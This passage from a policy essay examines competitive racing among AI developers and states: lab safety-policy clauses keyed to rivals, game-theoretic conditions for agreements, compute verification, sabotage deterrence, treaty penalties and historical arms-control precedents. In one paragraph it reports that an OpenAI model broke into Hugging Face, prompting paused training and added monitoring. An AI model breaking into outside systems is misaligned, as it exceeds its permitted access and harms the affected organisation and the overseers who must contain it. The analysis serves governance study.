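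Apple waited until June 2024 to announce its main set of generative AI features, and it relied on OpenAI for some of them. At the end of June 2023, with no chatbot of its own, it was still worth more than $3 trillion. Google had more to fear from ChatGPT because its business depends on answering questions, while Apple sells devices. But Apple's experience shows that even a direct competitor in the technology industry could wait well over a year after ChatGPT's release to respond.

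### DeepSeek's R1

In September 2024, OpenAI showed a new kind of model that reasons at length before it answers. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model of comparable quality. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model and said that model's final training run had cost under $6 million. On 27 January, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

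That evening OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 and said his company would bring forward some releases. Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model, but it had planned this before R1 came out. Altman had said on 17 January that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away. R1 helped companies and politicians justify huge investments they had already chosen. On 3 January Microsoft had disclosed its plan to spend $80 billion on data centres, and OpenAI and its partners had been preparing their $500 billion Stargate project before they announced it on 21 January.

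The better evidence that companies follow one another is in how they released their models. The Chinese search company Baidu, which had argued for keeping models closed, announced in February that it would make its own openly available. Altman said on 31 January that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and in August it released open-weight language models for the first time since 2019. Neither company had seemed likely to do this so soon, and releasing a model openly is harder to reverse than most other responses to a rival.

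Others responded without racing. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app over its handling of personal data. Amodei argued that R1 was roughly what one would expect from falling costs, and that the United States should respond by tightening export controls on advanced chips.

It is harder to tell whether R1 affected safety testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, down from months, and that people familiar with the matter blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient. Competition was already intense before R1, so even if it did shorten testing, DeepSeek may have contributed little.

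### What safety policies allow when a rival moves

Some companies have written down in advance how they might respond to a less careful rival. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, to cover cases in which another developer builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In such cases, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

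Fortune (2025) reported that the clause quickly drew criticism. Its conditions limit it, especially the requirement to announce any change, which would let outsiders see when OpenAI had used the clause. The test of overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because the worse a rival behaves, the smaller the risk added by any other company seems. Suppose a rival's release creates a 10 percent chance of a severe attack, and each other company that relaxes its safeguards adds 1 percentage point. Each could call its own contribution small, but ten of them would double the risk. If every company only had to be slightly more careful than the rival, the least careful company would in effect set the standard for the rest.

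OpenAI is rewriting the policy, most of which dates from 2023, because its models are approaching or reaching the policy's highest danger levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It does not seem to have published a replacement by early December 2026, so the 2025 clause still stands. OpenAI announced the rewrite in August, after one of its models had broken into Hugging Face. It had also paused training for about two weeks and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The new monitoring for its most capable models uses roughly 20 percent more computing power (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Its rivals had not agreed to slow down in return, so a leading company could still accept delay and expense despite competition.

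Google DeepMind's wording was broader and did not set out conditions like OpenAI's. The company wrote in its 2025 framework that some safeguards do society much less good unless everyone adopts them, and that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April and adds "tracked capability levels", which come below the critical levels at which the strictest requirements apply. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged it an improvement overall but found that it still relies on the company's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

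Anthropic has changed its policy the most. The first version, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless project by a rogue state, and only after consulting governments. A footnote in the 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without adequate ones, because Anthropic would be adding little to the risk. The main rule was still strict. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic would pause training if a new model was at least as capable as one that needed stronger security and that security was not yet in place.

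Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive who told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

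An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in particular circumstances involving "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
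- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race against a careless rival, the most dangerous situation in the race models. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it does not promise to. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival is careless before it relaxes its safeguards, so they stay in place when it is unsure. Anthropic's second commitment, by contrast, binds it only if it has strong evidence that all its competitors are careful. A single competitor that kept its safety work secret could leave Anthropic unsure, and therefore free to go on.

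Nobody had directly forced the change. Anthropic wrote in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for pressure it expected. The second commitment lets outsiders partly check its reasons. If competitors made strong safety cases in public and Anthropic still refused to match them, outsiders could conclude that it had used competition as an excuse.

These commitments may matter soon. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, in a securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Because OpenAI is so close, the commitment for a clear leader is unlikely to apply, and it would be hard to show that every competitor had made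 a strong safety case.

On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to work on security, and Amodei said he might delay it further if he was not satisfied by January (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes the pause as applying to general release, so it need not slow the company's own use of its models.

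Companies can also follow each other towards more caution. Anthropic published the first safety policy of this kind in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that accompanied the delay, describes one way this happens. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A rival can copy a safety policy in a few months and rewrite it just as quickly, as Anthropic did with its own, but it cannot easily undo the faster research it began to keep up.

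## What keeps an agreement from breaking down

The safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic make each company's caution depend partly on what its rivals do. Developers who agree to hold back can similarly each threaten to race if they catch another cheating, and keep to the agreement as long as the others do. Because real rivals face this choice month after month, a cheater has to weigh what it gains now against losing its rivals' restraint later. The threat would not work in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, since there is no later round in which to carry it out.

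### How long cheating can go unnoticed

Suppose two developers choose every month whether to hold back or race. Each earns *R* in a month when both hold back and *P* when both race. A developer that races while its rival holds back earns *T*, where *T* > *R* > *P*.

Each developer multiplies next month's payoff by a weight *d*, the following month's by *d*², and so on. The weight is below 1 because developers prefer earlier gains and because the contest may end before later gains arrive. If a developer values a gain next month at 99 percent of the same gain today, and the contest has a 4 percent chance of ending each month, *d* is 0.99 × 0.96, or about 0.95.

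Both threaten to race for good once they discover cheating. If neither cheats, each expects *R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *d*). A cheater whose rival takes *k* months to notice earns *T* for *k* months and *P* from then on, for a total of:

*T*(1 − *d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*) + *Pd*ᵏ/(1 − *d*)

Holding back is at least as good if *R* ≥ *T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *Pd*ᵏ. Rearranging gives the condition for the agreement to hold:

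*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

If *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. With *d* at 0.95, the condition is met as long as detection takes no more than 13 months, because 0.95¹³ is about 0.51 and 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49. With *d* at 0.8, the limit is 3 months.

For a developer as patient as the one above, *d* falls to 0.8 when the monthly chance of the contest ending rises from 4 to about 19 percent. An agreement could therefore hold while a decisive breakthrough looks distant and fail as it comes closer, even if the inspectors stay the same. If detection takes six months, the agreement fails once *d* drops below about 0.89.

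A known end date would be even worse. Neither developer has anything to lose by cheating in the last month, so neither can rely on the other's promise of restraint in that month. That removes the reason to hold back in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first.

### A prize that ends the game

The threat of a new race also deters cheating only if the victim will still be able to race. Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can deter the other by threatening to retaliate, however long they expect to live in the same town, because the victim would be dead.

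A decisive advantage in AI could have the same effect. With *d* at 0.95 and a six-month delay in detection, keeping the agreement is worth 60 in the example above and cheating is worth about 41. Suppose the cheater might win outright by the end of those six months, and that winning would be worth 1,000 at that point. Cheating is then the better choice if the chance of winning is above about 2.6 percent. If winning were worth 276, the chance would have to be above about 10 percent. Faster detection reduces both the cheater's gains and its chance of winning, while harsher punishment matters only if the cheater fails to win.

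Fearon also works out when an advantage in striking first rules out any stable peace. Suppose whichever of two states attacks first has a 75 percent chance of winning, and each side's losses from fighting equal a tenth of the value of what is at stake. Each state then needs at least 65 percent of the stakes to prefer peace, so no division can satisfy both, because their shares would add up to 130 percent. He doubts that this extreme case has caused many wars. He finds no evidence that European leaders reasoned this way even in July 1914, when they greatly overrated the offensive. He thinks such advantages more often make other disputes harder to settle.

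Fearon thinks that if each state would attack only because it expected the other to, talking should solve the problem. This challenges the view that the AI race is a stag hunt, because rivals who understood they were in a stag hunt should be able to agree to cooperate. But their assurances are hard to rely on, because a state in a prisoner's dilemma would offer the same ones.

### False alarms

Developers seldom see each other's choices directly, so they infer them from chip purchases, electricity use, hiring or a sudden improvement in a rival's products, any of which can mislead. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analyse this problem for firms that agree to limit output to keep prices high.

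In one economic model of a cartel, each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price may mean a firm has overproduced, or only that customers are buying less. The firms agree on a trigger price, and when the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed time before returning to the agreement.

No firm in the model ever cheats, and all of them know that weak demand caused the low price. They still start a price war, because if they let one low price pass, a firm could overproduce next time and blame demand. These price wars hold the cartel together, although from outside they look like its collapse.

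A temporary punishment limits the damage from a false alarm, but it has to be long enough to deter. With the payoffs above and *d* at 0.95, the minimum depends heavily on how soon a rival notices cheating:

| Months before the rival notices | Shortest period of racing that deters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months |
| 6 | 9 months |
| 12 | 38 months |
| 14 or more | No period is long enough |

Suppose there is also a 2 percent chance of a false alarm each month. If every alarm starts a permanent race, the agreement is worth about 49 to each developer instead of 60, and has slightly less than a 50 percent chance of lasting three years. If an alarm leads to only 18 months of racing, the agreement is worth about 53, and the threat of racing still deters a developer whose cheating would go unnoticed for six months.

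False alarms would probably do more harm to AI developers than to a cartel. Firms can cut output again after a price war and be roughly where they started, but after 18 months of racing, the developers would have much more capable systems, and one of them might already have won. However, developers with a right to inspect each other could respond to an alarm by inspecting before anyone started to race, whereas the firms in Green and Porter's model cannot identify a cheat or punish one firm alone.

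### When power is about to shift

Agreements can fail even when both sides have full information and neither has cheated. In another of Fearon's models, two states divide something worth 1 each year. The rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps everything from then on.

Suppose each state values next year at 0.9 of this one, so the whole stream is worth 10. The rising state has a 50 percent chance of winning a war this year and an 80 percent chance from next year on. The declining state would lose 1 by fighting, whether or not it won. Fighting now is therefore worth half of 10, minus 1, or 4, to the declining state.

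If the declining state waits, the rising state can offer it everything this year, which is worth 1. But from next year the rising state will leave it only 0.1 a year, because by then the declining state could do no better by fighting. Waiting is therefore worth a total of 1.9, less than attacking now, so the declining state attacks. Both states would prefer an even split every year, worth 5 to each, to war, but the rising state cannot commit to that split once it is stronger.

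The declining state in this model fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, not because it fears being attacked. An AI leader that promises to share its gains after building superintelligence faces the same problem. Its rivals may believe the promise is sincere and still doubt that anything would make the leader keep it. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning in this way and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state builds superintelligence, mainly because of such commitment problems.

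Powell (2006), another political scientist, argues that preventive war, first strikes and fights over strategic territory have the same basic cause, which is that a large and rapid shift in power makes today's promises unreliable. If the rising state's chance of winning grew only from 50 to 55 percent, waiting could be worth as much as 4.15 to its rival in the example, and the rival would have no reason to attack. Fearon notes that a rising state may even gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. For AI, that could mean sharing chips or control of a joint project, or developing more slowly so that rivals have time to adjust.

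Fearon treats fear of decline as one of several causes of war. German leaders in 1914 dreaded Russia's growing power and took great risks because of it, but they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

### What inspectors could check

Most plans for verifying AI agreements focus on the specialised chips that train and run large models, because data and algorithms are easy to copy. By contrast, large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and computation can be counted (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

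According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm both that owners are using known chips as declared and that nobody has a large number of undeclared chips.

At a declared data centre, an owner might have to prove that its chips are only running finished models, that those models have passed certain safety tests, or that a training run uses agreed code and data. These examples come from *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* by Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification tools and so has a commercial interest in the field. Inspectors could record data passing between chips, rerun a sample of the declared work on machines both sides trust, and compare the results. Power meters would show roughly whether the declared work accounted for all the computing. The owner could keep its models and data confidential.

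*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assesses several kinds of agreement under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and training spread over many small sites.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
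| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A joint project is easy to verify because its members can see what it does with their money and chips. Rules on computation are harder to verify because a state has to prove that something did not happen on computers that hold its secrets. Harack and colleagues propose installing special verification hardware in each data centre and analysing confidential records in a separate data centre that both sides have checked.

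Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. He estimates that meters built into chips to count computation, for example, would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. That is a long time, given that the AI industry's own employees think it may be close to automating AI research.

The rate of false alarms is also largely unknown. In cooperative tests, software that classifies chips' work has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy. If such software wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent jobs, it would raise 50 false alarms for every 1,000 of those jobs. According to Ansari, nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training runs from their power use. Green and Porter's model shows why the false-alarm rate matters as much as the chance of catching a cheat.

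Finding undeclared chips is a separate problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and argues that tracking new chips is feasible. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Chips that companies have already bought are harder to account for. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities housing only 15 percent.

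Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could probably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to become impractical before the other tasks do, as developers need less computing power to reach a given capability. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking the chips themselves rather than relying on finding rogue data centres.

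Better algorithms reduce the computing power that AI development requires, so a durable halt might also have to cover research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including protected whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. He warns that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

The methods that rely on people are available soonest. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work could give some assurance with little preparation, though how much depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. They expect the technical methods to need substantial further research before they are dependable.

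*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that the United States and China could start by simply giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a December 2026 post by David (in Somerville), who is not an expert, is more cautious. It says that a pause today would probably mean shutting down data centres and checking them with inspectors and satellites, and that better verification tools would let the data centres reopen.

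The two views are compatible if governments would tolerate intrusive audits, but getting them to do so is the hard part. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens with the talks of early 1963 on a complete nuclear test ban, when the American and Soviet positions differed only on how many inspections each side would allow a year. Auditors of AI systems would see much more than a seismic station records, and a company's data centres may hold military work alongside commercial models.

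Engineers have begun building pilot verification systems. Amodo is testing its method on one rack of chips, and the start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification tools and publishes the results, including failures. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include researchers from the United States and China, argues that verification could allow more cooperation on cross-border risks.

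### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A state that cannot wait for verification might threaten to stop its rival by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

In a standoff based on mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that saw a rival bidding for superintelligence would first sabotage the project covertly. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, to strikes on data centres. Each side would expect this and hold back from making such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position because AI projects are easy enough to sabotage.

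The threat of sabotage appears to solve the gunslingers' problem because it works before anyone wins and doesn't require trust, but the sabotage has to be very reliable. In the earlier example with a prize of 1,000, suppose a cheater is sure to finish in six months unless somebody stops it. If being stopped means nothing worse than a return to racing, sabotage has to succeed more than 97 percent of the time to deter the cheater. Physical attacks could deter it with a lower success rate because they would leave it worse off, but they would also raise the risk of war.

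*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also considers such a regime a possible default. It points out that the regime is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has the means to disrupt it. As precedents, it cites Allied sabotage of Germany's wartime nuclear research, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage against North Korea. These cases show that states sabotage dangerous projects, but they are poor evidence for mutual deterrence, because all three targets had gone ahead despite the risk of sabotage, and North Korea succeeded in building nuclear weapons.

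*Against racing to AGI* suggests that sabotage may also become impossible if better security protects AI projects from cyberattacks and covert interference. States could then deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. A state might go ahead with its project because it wrongly doubts that its rival would risk a wider war over a data centre.

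It is also unclear what should trigger an attack, since training runs look alike from outside. A false alarm would lead to sabotage or bombing instead of a faster race. If states struck at every large project, they would be attacking much of each other's economies.

Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would sit by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, so threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone recommends them. To make these threats less likely to cause a war, *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests making the steps of escalation clear in advance, building data centres far from cities, and using inspections to show that a project is harmless.

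This is a good answer to anyone who thinks governments could stay out of such a standoff, but it does less to show that the standoff would be stable. The last of the proposed measures also depends on the same verification tools that an ordinary agreement would need, and if those tools worked well, an agreement would be a safer way to use them. Deterrence by sabotage is more plausible as a backstop for a government that finds a rival cheating and has only months to respond.

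### Treaties with penalties

In its *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty, MIRI says it believes superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), would ban large-scale training and set up a technical body to verify how owners use their chips. The body could limit how fast chips compute or exchange data, so that they could run existing AI services but not train new models. Chips whose use it could not verify would have to stay switched off.

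In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI discussed penalties ranging from sanctions to destroying infrastructure. The harshest penalty is the same as in MAIM, but under the proposal a state would know in advance which violations would lead to it, and inspectors would have a chance to clear up mistakes.

Penalties give inspectors more time to detect cheating. In the repeated game, a penalty of *F* a month on a detected cheater changes the condition to *d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P* + *F*). If *F* is 4, the longest detection time that can still deter cheating rises from 13 months to 27 when *d* is 0.95, and from 3 months to 6 when *d* is 0.8.

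A threat to punish violations has to be believable. The threat to resume racing is believable because, once an agreement has collapsed, racing is each side's best response to a rival that races. Sanctions and strikes are less believable because they also hurt whoever imposes them, and a government may prefer to overlook a violation, particularly an ambiguous one. Penalties that do little harm to the side imposing them are therefore valuable, even if they are milder.

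Withholding chips is an obvious penalty to consider, because few companies can make them. MIRI's draft includes controls on chip exports and limits on outsiders' access to cloud computing, which would penalise states that never joined as well as those that cheated. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare also include switches that can disable chips. Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve any use of such switches, since anyone who controlled them alone would have enormous power over everyone else.

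An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), relies more on consultation. It provides for a hotline, whistleblower protection, and a conference at least once a year to check that enforcement is adequate. A yearly meeting could update the rules, but it would be too slow to catch cheating if the agreement could tolerate only a three-month delay. The draft also commits members to sharing the benefits of safe AI. In the repeated game, that would raise the value of keeping the agreement, and unlike a penalty, it wouldn't require anyone to start a confrontation.

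Treaties can take longer to negotiate than AI companies take to produce several generations of models. The START nuclear treaty of 1991 followed nine years of intermittent talks, according to the notes to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It. Voluntary agreements are quicker but may have no penalties. Six technology companies signed a one-page accord at the White House in September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it states no consequences for ignoring it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

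## Past agreements that were broken and that held

Governments have not yet signed a treaty to slow AI down, so there are no violations of one to study. They have agreed to limit warships, nuclear tests, biological weapons and chemicals, and sometimes one party later stopped complying. Those cases, along with that of a scientist who defied prevailing opinion on gene editing, give some idea of what a defector gains, how long the others take to notice, how they punish the defector, and whether they eventually do the same.

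### The naval limits of 1922 to 1936

In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to scrap battleships and largely stop building new ones. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. In return for accepting less, Japan got a ban on new fortifications on many Pacific islands, which left the American fleet short of bases near Japan.

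The treaty worked well for about five years, according to the historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute. Navies scrapped ships on schedule and finance ministers cut their budgets. But Admiral Kanji Katō and his followers in the Japanese navy never accepted a limit of 60 percent of American tonnage and held out for 70. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, gave Japan just under 70 percent in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60 percent in heavy cruisers, which admirals on both sides thought essential. Katō lost that fight, then gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts.

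Japan left the agreement legally. It gave notice on 29 December 1934, and its withdrawal took effect on 31 December 1936, according to the UK Parliament record of the treaty. In its *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934), the U.S. State Department expressed regret but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. Japan still wanted a new agreement that would allow it as large a fleet as the others. When they refused, its delegates walked out of a conference in London on 15 January 1936.

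Nobody punished Japan for withdrawing from the treaty. American and British leaders expected to win any race that followed, and the United States was already rebuilding its fleet. In 1934, months before Japan gave notice that it would leave, Congress approved more than 100 ships and more than 1,000 aircraft. The programme stayed within the treaty limits, and it appealed to politicians partly because they now saw government spending as a way out of the Depression.

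The United States, Britain and France tried to carry on without Japan, signing a 1936 agreement that kept some limits and set up an exchange of information about new ships (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). In 1938, after Japan refused to say what it was building, they raised the limit per battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

Japan gained less from withdrawing than its admirals had hoped. It built the Yamato class, the most heavily armed battleships in the world, but Dingman argues that these wasted money and distracted the navy from intelligence and anti-submarine warfare. He thinks the limits collapsed mainly because the conditions behind them had changed. By 1936 fleet ratios had become a measure of national standing, so Japan would not accept less than parity and the other powers would not grant it. The wish for a race already existed when Japan's withdrawal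 removed the legal obstacle to one.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests operated without a treaty. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all rushed through tests in the weeks before that date. The Soviet Union had agreed to the talks but not to the pause, and kept testing until 3 November. Eisenhower objected in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), but the United States did not respond with tests of its own. Neither side then tested for almost three years.

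It is debatable whether an agreement still existed in 1961. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower said that the pause would end on 31 December and that the United States was free to resume testing, though it would announce its intention first. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that testing would resume that autumn. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) reports that Sakharov argued it was unnecessary, and Khrushchev told him to leave politics to politicians. Within four months the scientists designed and built a 100-megaton bomb, which they set off at half strength on 30 October. The Soviet government announced the end of its moratorium on 30 August. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that American intelligence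 knew about the announcement beforehand. The warning apparently came too late to do much more than draft a reply. The Soviet Union began testing on 1 September and carried out 45 tests in 65 days.

The Americans had been making quieter preparations. Ogle (1985), in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*, an official history, says the United States disbanded its organisation for overseas tests but built eight or ten usable test sites in Nevada, some of them labelled as seismic research. By mid-August 1961 it had about 20,000 feet of tunnels there. Officials turned down some further work because they had been told to do nothing the press might notice.

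Those tunnels let the United States respond quickly. Kennedy authorised underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place on 15 September. By that weekend the Soviet series had reached its eleventh test, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until late April 1962, partly because Kennedy hesitated and partly because it had to rebuild its Pacific test organisation.

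Everyone knew about the Soviet tests almost at once, but the Soviet Union still had nearly eight months in which it was testing in the atmosphere and the United States was not. In the repeated game, a slow response helps a cheater as much as slow detection does.

The Soviet Union gained useful data from its head start. In a 1962 broadcast address, published by the White House as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, Kennedy said the tests had brought the Soviet Union large gains in powerful, lightweight warheads but had not made it superior. He feared that another unanswered series might make it so. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe found that the Soviet Union was catching up, according to Time's *The Atom Decision to Test*.

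According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), Khrushchev told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, on 6 September that Western threats over Berlin had left him no choice but to resume testing. He also complained that nobody was appealing to the French to stop. He thus blamed other countries for his decision, as countries that follow usually do, even though the Soviet Union had resumed first. Nehru warned him that the United States might resume testing too, and that tempers would rise step by step.

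Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again accept a moratorium without inspection. He rejected another pause in which American tests would be kept ready, because he thought good scientists would not stay focused on an experiment that might never happen. The two superpowers carried out more than 200 nuclear tests during 1961 and 1962.

The United States and the Soviet Union kept negotiating anyway. In January 1963 Kennedy postponed underground tests in Nevada while talks continued, though his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963) ruled out another indefinite moratorium. The two sides still disagreed about inspections for underground explosions, which are hard to tell from earthquakes. The treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on 5 August 1963 therefore banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under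 water, where each country could detect the others' explosions without inspectors.

That treaty ended atmospheric testing by its three signatories, although France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere for years. It did less to slow the arms race. Burr and Montford argue that it helped the superpowers develop weapons, because underground tests became routine.

### The secret Soviet germ weapons

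The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The British draft had also banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions, according to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland. The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, just before the signing, and the Soviet Union was already violating the convention when it came into force in March 1975.

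NDU Press (2016) reports that the expanded programme used genetic engineering to create microbes better suited to weapons than those in nature. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated biological weapons programme any country has undertaken.

Outsiders were slow to discover the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised the matter the following year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got detailed evidence only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force.

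The Soviet Union went almost unpunished. American and British leaders pressed Gorbachev in private, and a few joint inspections followed, but by then both governments wanted him to succeed and had more important issues to settle with him.

The United States did not restart its own offensive programme. President Nixon had ended it in 1969, before there was a treaty, because his government thought germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and news of Soviet cheating did not change that view. The Soviet Union gained a large stock of knowledge and weapons, but no obvious advantage over a rival that could retaliate with nuclear missiles.

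Without inspections, the United States also could not prove that it had stopped. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who emigrated in 1992, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too.

### Illegal CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It banned worldwide production of one of them, CFC-11, from 2010. Manufacturers had used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and elsewhere reported that annual CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, when they should have been falling.

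The people violating the ban on CFC-11 were probably making cheap foam, according to NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)*. They had been doing so for five or six years before scientists raised the alarm, and it took another year to find out roughly where some of them were. In May 2019, researchers traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to the area around the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to Inside Climate News' *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant’s Mysterious Rise to East China*.

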